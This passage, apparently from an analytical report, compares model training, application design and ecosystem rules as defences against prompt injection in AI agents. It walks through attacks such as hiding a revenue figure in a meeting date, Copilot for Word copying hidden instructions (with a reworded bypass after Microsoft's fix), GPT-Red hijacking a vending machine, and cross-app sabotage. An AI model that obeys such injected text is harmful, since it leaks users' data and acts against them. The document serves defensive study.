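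By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One family of direct attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol. OpenAI also says it found no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals. This is the best evidence for the model-first view, because the gains came from training alone and would benefit any product built on the model.

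GPT-Red also showed how much a test's results depend on the tester. OpenAI rebuilt an earlier red-teaming contest with GPT-5.1 as the target and compared GPT-Red with human attackers on the same scenarios, which were new to GPT-Red. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many attempts each side had, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it tried more times. Even so, a company that had used only the human testers would have thought its model was much safer than it was.

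SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that develop over several turns of conversation and limited in its ability to test injections in images. Models that train against it presumably get less practice with both kinds of attack.

### How well current models resist

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in its internal tests, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. Those tests use GPT-Red's automated attacks, and OpenAI also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach, so one would expect the model to do well on them.

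An outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan measures how often at least one attack succeeds within a set number of attempts, across coding, tool use and computer use. On 1,810 attacks from contests in the first part of 2026, attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested with its safeguards switched on, so the improvement can't all be credited to training.

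Anthropic also reports results from Gray Swan. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), one attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts did in 2.0%. The figures from the two companies look like this:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Anthropic's figures | Success within 15 attempts, OpenAI's figures |
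|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) is slightly more cautious, reporting that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Anthropic adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In agent tests without production safeguards, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting injection therefore seems to be a separate skill from refusing harmful users, and a new model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

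One of OpenAI's tests comes closer to the cross-system case. Researchers gave an agent a browsing task in which it would come across a simulated message board. Messages on the board encouraged improper actions, such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of trials and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate doesn't predict how often it would follow such instructions in ordinary use. Astra's result is encouraging, but it comes from a single kind of environment.

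### Why the rates do not compare

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both columns of the table, with a rate of 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. Both companies used a Gray Swan benchmark and allowed 15 attempts, but they probably used different sets of attacks or different versions of the model. Because the same model's rate differs by seven percentage points between the columns, the gap between Opus 5 in one column and Astra in the other is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

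The number of attempts makes a larger difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan test. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. The later figures can't be calculated from the first. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would almost always succeed. The observed 63% suggests that the model was vulnerable in some scenarios and quite resistant in others.

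A model's resistance also depends on the setting in which it is used. VentureBeat compared two results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. A company could therefore use accurate figures to present the same model as completely resistant or as very likely to fall to a persistent attacker.

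Companies also change their attackers between tests. Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 in a browser with no added safeguards. VentureBeat reports a rate of 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8, also without safeguards. The rate probably rose because Anthropic had made its attacks stronger, since the table containing the later figure shows steady improvement from one model generation to the next. Added safeguards reduced the rates to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, so most of the protection in Anthropic's browser at that time came from outside the model.

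The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, with safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. The result is impressive, but 129 scenarios is a fairly small number. Even if they were a random sample of what an agent will encounter, a true failure rate of around 2% would be compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers also look for the scenarios in which the agent fails, rather than sampling at random.

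### No rate above zero is a guarantee

For this reason, many security specialists reject relying on a success rate. A bridge that fails under one load in a million may be safe enough if the loads arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds the one text in a million that works can send it to everyone. Even a very low rate also leads to successful attacks over enough exposures.

David C developed a version of this objection in December 2025 by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix, because a language model processes instructions and data in the same way,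 by predicting the next token. He describes ranking, marking and detection as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. In his view, a language model is therefore an "inherently confusable" deputy, and developers should plan for the risk that remains.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, even though it has perhaps the largest programme for training models to resist prompt injection. It compared prompt injection to online scams, wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and added that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult. Anthropic agrees that no browser agent is immune and considers even a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk.

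These statements are older than Opus 5 and Astra, and the rates have fallen a long way since. But David C's argument concerns the lack of a boundary inside the model, which none of the 2026 results has changed. That lack means nobody can prove a model safe by pointing to its design, but it doesn't show that training can't make failures extremely rare. David C writes in one place that injection may never be totally mitigated and in another that the risk can't be mitigated. His argument supports the first claim better than the second.

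Supporters of the model-first approach can reply that organisations already rely on people, who also fall for false instructions. Nobody demands proof that an employee will never believe a phishing email. OpenAI says it wants users to trust its agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". On this view, the aim is to make attacks take so much effort that most attackers give up or choose another target. Lower success rates help because an attack that needs hundreds of attempts takes more work to develop. David C also points out that failed attempts to use tools can alert defenders before one succeeds.

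The comparison with people is fair up to a point, but a model is easier to practise on. Before GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, it refined its attacks on a close simulation of the machine. Its attacks on the real machine achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. The machine's operators would never have seen the failed attempts in the simulation. A criminal would usually have a less accurate copy, but could still rent access to the same underlying model.

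Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Employees differ in which scams fool them, but an injection that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on another in a similar product. Under the model-first approach, an improvement to the model is meant to protect every product that uses it, but an undiscovered flaw can expose them all for the same reason.

Organisations limit what each employee may do rather than relying on judgement alone. A large payment, for example, may need a second signature. David C recommends similar limits for AI systems, with ordinary software restricting the actions a model can take. He suggests that a system that could not tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

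## The case for securing each application

A developer can also assume that some injection will eventually fool the model, and build the product so that a fooled model can do little harm. Microsoft's security team holds this view and compares it to how software makers handle memory bugs. These companies cannot find every bug, so they add protections that stop attackers from exploiting the rest.

On this view, the most important protections are deterministic, meaning they rule out a specific kind of attack however the model behaves. After Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through the address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route and then blocked certain untrusted links. It also lets customers keep files with a sensitivity label away from Copilot, since a model cannot leak a file it never receives. But this kind of blocking has to cover every route by which data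 can leave, and EchoLeak used one that Microsoft had missed.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Closing exits one at a time is slow work, so others ask which abilities an agent should never have together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

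An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can write, and can send data out. Removing any one of these three capabilities prevents the theft. Willison pointed out that Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak attack. GitHub's official MCP server had them too, because it could read public issues that anyone can write, read private code repositories and publish changes. Willison has little faith in products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade".

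Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can detect injections reliably, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Property C is broader than Willison's version. It includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

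Meta's example is an email agent that reads new messages, searches the inbox and sends replies. Its developer could remove property A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, or B by running the agent without real data. To remove C, the developer could restrict replies to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. An agent can also change configuration partway through. It might browse the web first and then open internal systems, as long as it permanently loses its ability to communicate when it makes that switch.

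The "trusted recipients" option keeps data inside the company, but an attacker may still do harm with an internal email that asks a colleague to approve something risky or ignore an alert. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives this as a reason not to exempt internal mail from review.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle than Meta's. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that could harm the system or its surroundings. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models. Each of their six patterns therefore gives up some flexibility:

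- **Action selector.** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch an order link or point to a settings page.
- **Plan then execute.** The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. If the user wants today's schedule sent to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. A planted calendar entry can change what the email says but cannot add a step.
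- **Map-reduce.** A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can pass itself off as an invoice but cannot affect how the agent treats other files.
- **Dual LLM.** A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes the quarantined model's results along as named variables, which the privileged model can use without seeing what is in them. Willison proposed this in 2023.
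- **Code then execute.** The model writes a complete program for the task, and the program then runs on the outside data.
- **Context minimisation.** The system deletes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer, so an injection in the request cannot shape the answer.

How much the user loses depends on the job. The user of an email assistant loses little if it plans its actions before reading any email, because the sequence of actions seldom needs to depend on what an email says. With a coding agent the user loses a lot. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found, the agent sees outside code only as a formal description, with method names limited to perhaps 30 characters, and never sees the documentation or examples a programmer would want.

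Most of the patterns also leave the attacker some influence over content. With a fixed plan, the assistant will send one email to the right person, but the attacker may still have written part of it through an injection.

### Tracking trust with labels

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, gives finer protection by tracking each piece of data through the task. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that Microsoft researchers built around this technique. FIDES works in three steps.

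1. **Label the data.** Every item carries an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, such as the set of people who may read it.
2. **Pass the labels on.** A result takes the lowest trust found among its inputs, so combining T with U gives U. Its permitted readers are the people who may read every input. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.
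3. **Check before acting.** A consequential tool call goes ahead only if the decision to make it and the values in it are all trusted. A call that sends information to a set of recipients R goes ahead only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of permitted readers.

Ordinary software does the checking, so an injected instruction cannot switch it off.

Under these rules, a normal agent that reads one outside email can take no consequential action for the rest of the task, because its whole context becomes untrusted. FIDES avoids this with an idea from the dual LLM pattern. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

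Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest three emails to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The planner fetches the emails into a variable, has a quarantined model summarise them into another variable, and sends the summary to the colleague. Because the planner chooses the tool and the recipient without seeing the emails' contents, an injection in them cannot redirect the message, though it can still corrupt the summary. For this task, the developer has to relax the third step slightly, requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message body.

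Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the content of the data, for instance when the user wants a calendar event only if someone has asked for a meeting. The quarantined model can then return just a yes or no. This one-bit answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a developer may reasonably let the planner act on it.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies similar ideas to the code-then-execute pattern. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program. As the program runs, CaMeL attaches provenance to each intermediate value and tool call, and a quarantined model converts free text into structured values (*ToolFence*, 2026). Security policies then determine which calls may proceed.

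FIDES plans one step at a time and can look at trusted results as it goes, but CaMeL has to write code for handling a tool's reply before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add a full description of every tool's output format to get reasonable performance. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job. It probably is for a developer with a fixed set of tools, but somebody would have to repeat it for each MCP server that a user connects.

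FIDES's guarantee has limits that matter for attacks between systems. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantee does not cover tool poisoning. The labels also track only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn a little from the pattern.

### A leak through an email reply

Confidentiality labels can stop a leak even when the injection works. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a Microsoft paper on access control for company AI systems, give an example with two people. Alice uses an email assistant that searches her mailbox for relevant material. Bob can send her email but cannot read anything of hers. Without any special rule, the attack goes like this:

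1. Bob sends a message proposing a meeting, with a hidden instruction that ties the date of the reply to a confidential revenue figure.
2. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply.
3. The assistant reads Bob's message, searches Alice's mailbox and finds that Project X's revenue is $7 million.
4. The draft suggests meeting on 7 May.
5. Alice sees an ordinary date and approves the message. Bob reads the revenue from the day of the month.

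Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant should use only material that everyone in the exchange may see, which they call participant-aware access control. The first two steps stay the same, but the rest changes:

3. The software notes that the reply will go to Bob. It passes a search result to the model only if both Alice and Bob have permission to read it, so the revenue document never enters the context.
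4. The model may still try to follow Bob's instruction, but it has no figure to encode.
5. Bob receives a date that tells him nothing.

If Bob had copied in Charlie, each document would need to be open to Charlie as well. When Alice wants to share something restricted, an assistant that shows her drafts can ask for her consent, but one that sends mail by itself has to leave the material out.

The main strength of this process is that it does not depend on recognising the injection. Alice's manager might ask for the same figure for good reasons, and that request could look identical to the injected one, but the manager has permission to see the figure and Bob does not.

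According to Bhatt and colleagues, CaMeL would not stop the leak. CaMeL protects the plan, but here the plan is what Alice asked for: search the mailbox and draft a reply. They also say that disguising the figure as a date would get around CaMeL's policies, but they give no experiment to support this, and it doesn't seem true of label tracking in general. If every result inherits its permitted readers from its inputs, "7 May" carries the revenue document's restrictions even though it looks like a date. FIDES's confidentiality check would then block the email to Bob. The participant-aware rule acts earlier, so Alice still gets a reply she can use.

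Microsoft has built part of the proposal into Copilot Tuning, which trains models further on a company's documents. A user can access such a model only if they may read all the company documents used to train it. The email rule remains a proposal, and Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how much useful material it would exclude. For a correspondent outside the company, the rule might leave little beyond the messages that person has already seen.

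### What the protection costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack settings, with injections meant to hijack the agent. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent, each with and without the policy checks. Both ran on GPT-4o, and the completion rates below weight the four settings equally.

| Agent | Policy checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
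|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 84% | 152 |
| Basic | Yes | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES | No | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES | Yes | 50% | 0 |

Switching from an unprotected agent to FIDES would reduce task completion from about 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but both agents in that comparison run under the same checks.

Part of the loss occurred because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, task completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%, and FIDES's average lead over the basic agent with checks doubled to 16 points. Better models should therefore reduce the loss in task completion that these designs cause.

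Other losses will remain because the checks are supposed to block those tasks. Many of the banking tasks have the agent read a file and do what it says, and an agent cannot do that while refusing instructions from files. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks required the agent to choose its actions from the data, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. Depending on the work, a company could lose very few or nearly half of the tasks it wanted the agent to do.

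The zeros in the table mean that no attack broke the policy, although some still influenced what the agent wrote. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers reviewed and discounted them. Across all the agents, the discounted cases included calls that the checks had blocked, Slack messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed some text without redirecting the agent.

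A separate test in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded less than 1% of the time, by AgentDojo's scoring, when both FIDES's policy and AgentDojo's tool filter were in place. The remaining successes were in the agent's final written answer, which the policy did not control.

*SPA* (2026) reports the least favorable results for labels. Its agent planned before reading any data, and attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time without information-flow control. Adding labels reduced this to zero but cut task completion from 53% to 29%. A 24-point drop in completion seems far too large for a 0.4-point reduction in attack success. But the comparison may understate the benefit of labels, because the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and an attacker who studied the planner might succeed more often against the version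 without them.

The benefit also depends on how vulnerable the model already is. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the same kind of attack succeeded 50.4% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.9% of the time against GPT-5.4 mini. As models become more resistant, the measured gain from restricting them shrinks, and a supporter of the model-first approach could say that it no longer justifies the drawbacks. Supporters of securing each application can reply that a policy check also stops attacks nobody has thought to test.

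(These comparisons use completion rates without an attack where possible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task needs, such as the bill the user wants to pay. No agent could finish those tasks, so scores under attack can make a defence look worse than it is.)

CaMeL also takes extra time and labour. *ToolFence* found it much slower than defences based on prompts or filters. CaMeL needs security policies, and the version tested in *CapLite* (2026) had a separate set for each of AgentDojo's settings.

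### Asking the user

When no other measure is enough, the application can ask the user to approve an action. For example, Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook can write an email, but the user has to send it. Approval can be very effective when requests are rare and easy to understand. It also lets the user do legitimate things that a fixed rule would forbid.

Asking users to approve an agent's actions works less well as requests multiply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways a design can fail even when it follows the Rule of Two. The evidence is mostly indirect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notifications in apps, which people find annoying and stop reading. It seems likely that users treat an agent's requests the same way, but those studies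 cannot show how often users would let an attack through.

A user's attention alone would not be enough. Alice read the draft and had no reason to question the date of 7 May. A hijacked coding agent could add a reference to a malicious package so that the developer installs it when the program fails to build. A user who isn't a programmer may not know what a command does, and someone listening to a draft through a smartwatch will catch less than someone reading it at a desk.

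Labels can reduce approval requests, because the agent needs to ask only about calls that fail a policy check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that this cut requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 on AgentDojo, with no loss in completed tasks. Labels can also make the requests more useful. Alice would notice the attack if she were asked whether Bob may see Project X's revenue, but not if she were asked whether she is happy with the draft.

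### Who sets the labels

An information-flow system depends on accurate labels, and most data doesn't come with any. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clean baseline, but it required knowing where the attacks would be. Developers of real products have to guess which fields attackers will use. If they miss one, an attacker can exploit it, and if they mark everything as untrusted, the agent will hardly be able to act.

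Confidentiality labels are a little easier to assign, because companies already keep permissions on their files and an email has a list of recipients. But permissions are often wrong, and someone may have shared an email beyond its listed recipients. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, because it then depends on a classifier that an attacker may be able to fool.

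Even rough labels would be better than treating every authorised request alike. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly argues that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't show which actions someone has authorised, so security teams have to check on whose behalf the agent is acting. In the ServiceNow attack, a trust label on the ticket's text would have given the platform a reason to refuse, even though the agents had the administrator's valid permissions.

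### Agents that need everything

Some of the most attractive agents need all three of the properties in Meta's rule. An assistant that handles a person's email overnight has to read messages from strangers, search private files and send replies while nobody is awake to approve them. Meta admits that background tasks like this fit its rule badly. It is looking into having other AI systems supervise such agents, but an attacker might fool those systems too.

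Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would rather not build such an agent with today's models, and instead recommend narrow agents, each with a clear job and a known boundary between trusted and untrusted data. This is good advice for a company that designs the whole product, but it doesn't help someone who combines tools from different suppliers. Willison makes this complaint about the design patterns and CaMeL, and thinks these users' only option is to avoid the trifecta themselves. Meta suggests that tools connecting through MCP could declare which of the three properties they have, so that software could warn about a dangerous mix. Many suppliers would have to agree to this.

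A well-secured application can also pass injected instructions to other applications. FIDES's policy let an agent send Slack messages after reading untrusted text, as long as the messages contained no links and revealed nothing confidential. Such a message does no harm inside the first application, but a colleague's assistant may treat it as a note from a trusted person because it arrives without its trust label. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note the same risk with email replies.

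## The case for treating it as an ecosystem problem

When one assistant's Slack message reaches another without its trust label, neither developer has made an obvious mistake. The weakness is in the handover, because the first product has labeled the text but has no way to pass the label on.

Some researchers conclude that the problem should be fixed across the ecosystem of models, applications, protocols, extension stores, vendors and operators that exchange content. They want common rules for what one system may do with text from another. Hardly anyone thinks such rules would be enough on their own. Even Wang and colleagues, who make the fullest case for isolating apps from one another, want models trained to rank their sources. Four arguments support the ecosystem view, but the evidence for them is uneven.

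### Harm in a system that nobody attacked

The developer of the hotel app in the Osaka example may lose customers over an error it could not have prevented. Wang and colleagues point out that users who see wrong results may disconnect the app.

Wang and colleagues also describe how a malicious app could sabotage a competitor by getting the model to apologise to the user instead of calling the rival's app. The rival's servers would receive fewer requests and no hostile traffic, so its developer couldn't find the cause in the logs. The evidence would be in the full text that the model received, which ChatGPT doesn't show to users. They haven't tested this attack, but it requires only the ability they demonstrated.

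Advice on securing each application doesn't help these developers. The hotel app's developer could follow every design pattern for agents and still be just as exposed, because the agent belongs to OpenAI.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, included "cascading failures" among its ten main risks for AI agents. SC Media reports that OWASP uses the term for one initial defect that grows into damage across a whole system, and that the symptoms include spread between tenants, the separate customers of a shared service.

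In the ChatGPT example, OpenAI controls the model, the store and the shared context, so it could isolate the apps without asking any other company. The attack shows that an innocent developer may be unable to protect an app, but it doesn't show that several companies have to act together. Zenity's demonstration with Jira and Cursor is better evidence for that, since different companies make the two products.

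### Trust labels that don't travel

Suppose an assistant marks a web page containing an attacker's text as untrusted and its user's notes as trusted. Under rules like those of FIDES, a summary of both is untrusted. The assistant posts the summary to a company chat channel, where messages have no field for a trust label. A second assistant reads the channel for a colleague. Its developer has set it to trust employees, and the sender is an employee, so it marks the message as trusted. Each product has followed its own rules, but the attacker's text is now marked as trusted.

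Documents can lose the record of where their content came from in the same way. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, got Copilot for Word to copy hidden instructions from a source document into the one it was drafting. Måløy explains, in a description quoted in *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026), that the new document can pass the instructions on even after the attacker's original is gone. Because the new file comes from an employee's own work, a rule against outside files probably wouldn't block it.

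*Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes a remedy that Lee and Tiwari call LLM tagging, which marks text written by an AI system so that the next agent can avoid following instructions in it. McHugh and colleagues work for Preamble, which sells AI defences and has a patent covering a stricter version. That version uses incompatible sets of tokens for trusted and untrusted text, so an attacker who can supply only ordinary text should be unable to imitate the trusted kind. But these tokens exist only inside a model's input. When the model's answer is sent as plain text to another company's product, the distinction is lost unless both companies have agreed on how to preserve it.

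The best argument for common rules is that even if a developer keeps excellent records inside one product, a label from it is useful to the next product only if that product's developer can read the label and has a reason to believe it.

### One design in many products

Separately built assistants often have the same weak points. Microsoft notes that most major assistants can be opened from a link that fills in the prompt, so an attacker can put text where the user's request would normally go. Wang and colleagues think Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are moving towards ChatGPT's design, in which several outside tools share one context, though they tested neither.

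Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, traces four attacks that different teams published within about ten days in July 2026 to a single flaw. One, published by the security company Manifold Security, involved Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension began certain built-in tasks when it detected a click, without checking that a person had made it. Another extension could therefore fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail.

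Claude was a confused deputy here, but the attack didn't depend on a model mistaking data for instructions. Checking that the click was real would stop this attack but not poisoned memory, another of the four, so "one flaw" is too simple a description.

The recurrence also has two possible explanations, which favour different remedies. If assistants share a weakness because every language model mixes instructions with data, the obvious place to fix it is in the models. If they share it because their developers made the same choices about links, clicks and shared contexts, common design rules would help more. The pre-filled prompts and the faked click clearly result from developers' choices. The shared context results partly from each cause, because the developers chose to combine several companies' text, which the model does not reliably separate.

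### Who can repair the flaw

In the hotel example, the user and the hotel app's developer are harmed, but only OpenAI can separate the apps. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it. If that is happening here, it should show up in how vendors respond to researchers.

Wang and colleagues reported their attack to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. By their account, OpenAI reviewed the report and ruled it out of scope because its bounty programme then treated prompt injection as model behaviour rather than a platform vulnerability. The undocumented options that make the attack harder to notice were still available to every connected app in May. Wang and colleagues believe the programme's rules covered data theft and faults in a model's training, but not a platform that lets one company's app interfere with another's.

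Sixteen days after they sent their report, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty. The new programme does accept third-party prompt injection, if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The programme also covers other potentially harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material.

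It is unclear whether the hotel attack would qualify, since Wang and colleagues published no success rates and a search for the wrong city might not count as serious harm. The 50% rule makes sense for a team that has to reproduce every report, but an attacker can profit from a much lower success rate. The stored injections in the earlier experiments succeeded in fewer than half of attempts on average, so a typical one would not meet the rule.

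OpenAI also requires anyone testing MCP risks to comply with third parties' terms of service. This protects companies that never agreed to the test, but a researcher following an injection through three companies' products has to satisfy three sets of terms. As a result, the attacks that pass through the most companies' products are the hardest to study lawfully.

A bounty decision is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes a problem, because it determines only what the company will pay for. Still, the two undocumented options give the externality argument some support. Wang and colleagues say OpenAI could withdraw them without affecting any documented feature, but it had not done so at least two months after the report.

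### Microsoft's 144 days

Måløy reported the Word attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* dates Microsoft's confirmation to 31 March. In early April, a redesigned editing feature blocked his original wording. He bypassed the block with a reworded version within the week, and Microsoft opened a second case. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. By the next day, Måløy had made the attack work on GPT-5.6.

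Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*, a Polish article, adds that the researcher then offered Microsoft another two weeks. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, while the usual deadline is 90 days. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* says he praised Microsoft's cooperation.

Microsoft replied, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, that it blocks malicious instructions "at multiple points" and that customers should treat unknown content with caution and review Copilot's output. CyberInsider (2026) confirms that the fixes stopped the original attack texts, but modified versions still worked.

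Microsoft had strong reasons to protect paying customers of its own product, and it tried twice, so the delay had little to do with indifference. The 144-day delay is better evidence that this kind of flaw is hard to fix than that the wrong party was in charge of fixing it.

Måløy found two other Copilot flaws in 2026. In one, a web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when the user asked for a summary. Microsoft fixed this for all customers. In the other, hidden instructions in outside emails could change meeting times in Outlook Copilot's daily summary, put internal material into replies to the attacker, or make Copilot report a cyberattack that had not happened. The Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* states that customers must act to fix the second flaw. According to iTnews, they have to enable the flag for external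 senders in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

EchoLeak had needed nothing from customers, as Microsoft told Fortune in 2025. The division of work therefore differs a good deal between flaws in closely related products:

| Copilot flaw | What the attacker could do | What customers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Extract confidential data | Nothing |
| Unwanted memory | Plant a lasting memory | Nothing |
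| Outlook | Alter summaries and replies | Enable the external-sender flag |
| Word | Alter documents and copy instructions into them | Check sources and results themselves |

The Outlook fix depends on provenance. A flag records that a message came from outside the organisation. The protection is missing wherever an administrator hasn't turned the flag on, and the employee who reads a false summary may be unable to change the setting.

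Public records of these flaws are also uneven. The industry identifies vulnerabilities by shared CVE numbers, but the Word attack had no dedicated one when Måløy published it, according to Playtech's Romanian report *O vulnerabilitate din Microsoft Copilot pentru Word poate ascunde instrucțiuni periculoase*. The Next Web reports that Microsoft did assign one to SearchLeak, a chain of flaws that could steal emails and files after a single click, and rated it critical. Microsoft also assigns CVE numbers to flaws that don't involve data theft, as the Outlook case shows, and the Word attack may have had none because it lacked a complete fix. A company that relies on CVE notices would have missed the Word attack.

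ServiceNow correctly told AppOmni that its agents were working as intended. But security teams usually look for departures from a design, and many cross-system effects happen while every system is working as designed. A vendor can therefore be right that a behaviour is intended and still leave customers with a problem that most of them won't discover in the documentation.

### What browsers and operating systems did

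Supporters of common rules often point out that computing has already solved a similar problem. An operating system gives each running program its own range of memory addresses, and the processor translates these using tables that only the operating system can change, so one program cannot refer to another's memory. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to Multics, a shared computer system of the 1960s. Android gives each app a separate user identity and lets apps exchange data through channels that check permissions, while iOS confines every app to a sandbox.

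AI assistants resemble phones in some important ways. Both run software from companies that have no reason to trust one another, and both become useful by letting that software share data. On a phone, the operating system assigns each app an identity and checks it in code that the app can't alter, but the text in ChatGPT's context has no such identity.

The Macintosh ran other companies' programs from 1984, but Apple did not give most users protected memory until Mac OS X in 2001. This does not fit Wang and colleagues' claim that the earlier platforms all built in isolation before they admitted outside developers. Wang and colleagues themselves mention browser extensions and early Android as platforms whose security matured after outsiders had arrived. This history is mildly encouraging for AI companies because isolation can come late, but it also suggests that the change could take many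 years and break a lot of existing software.

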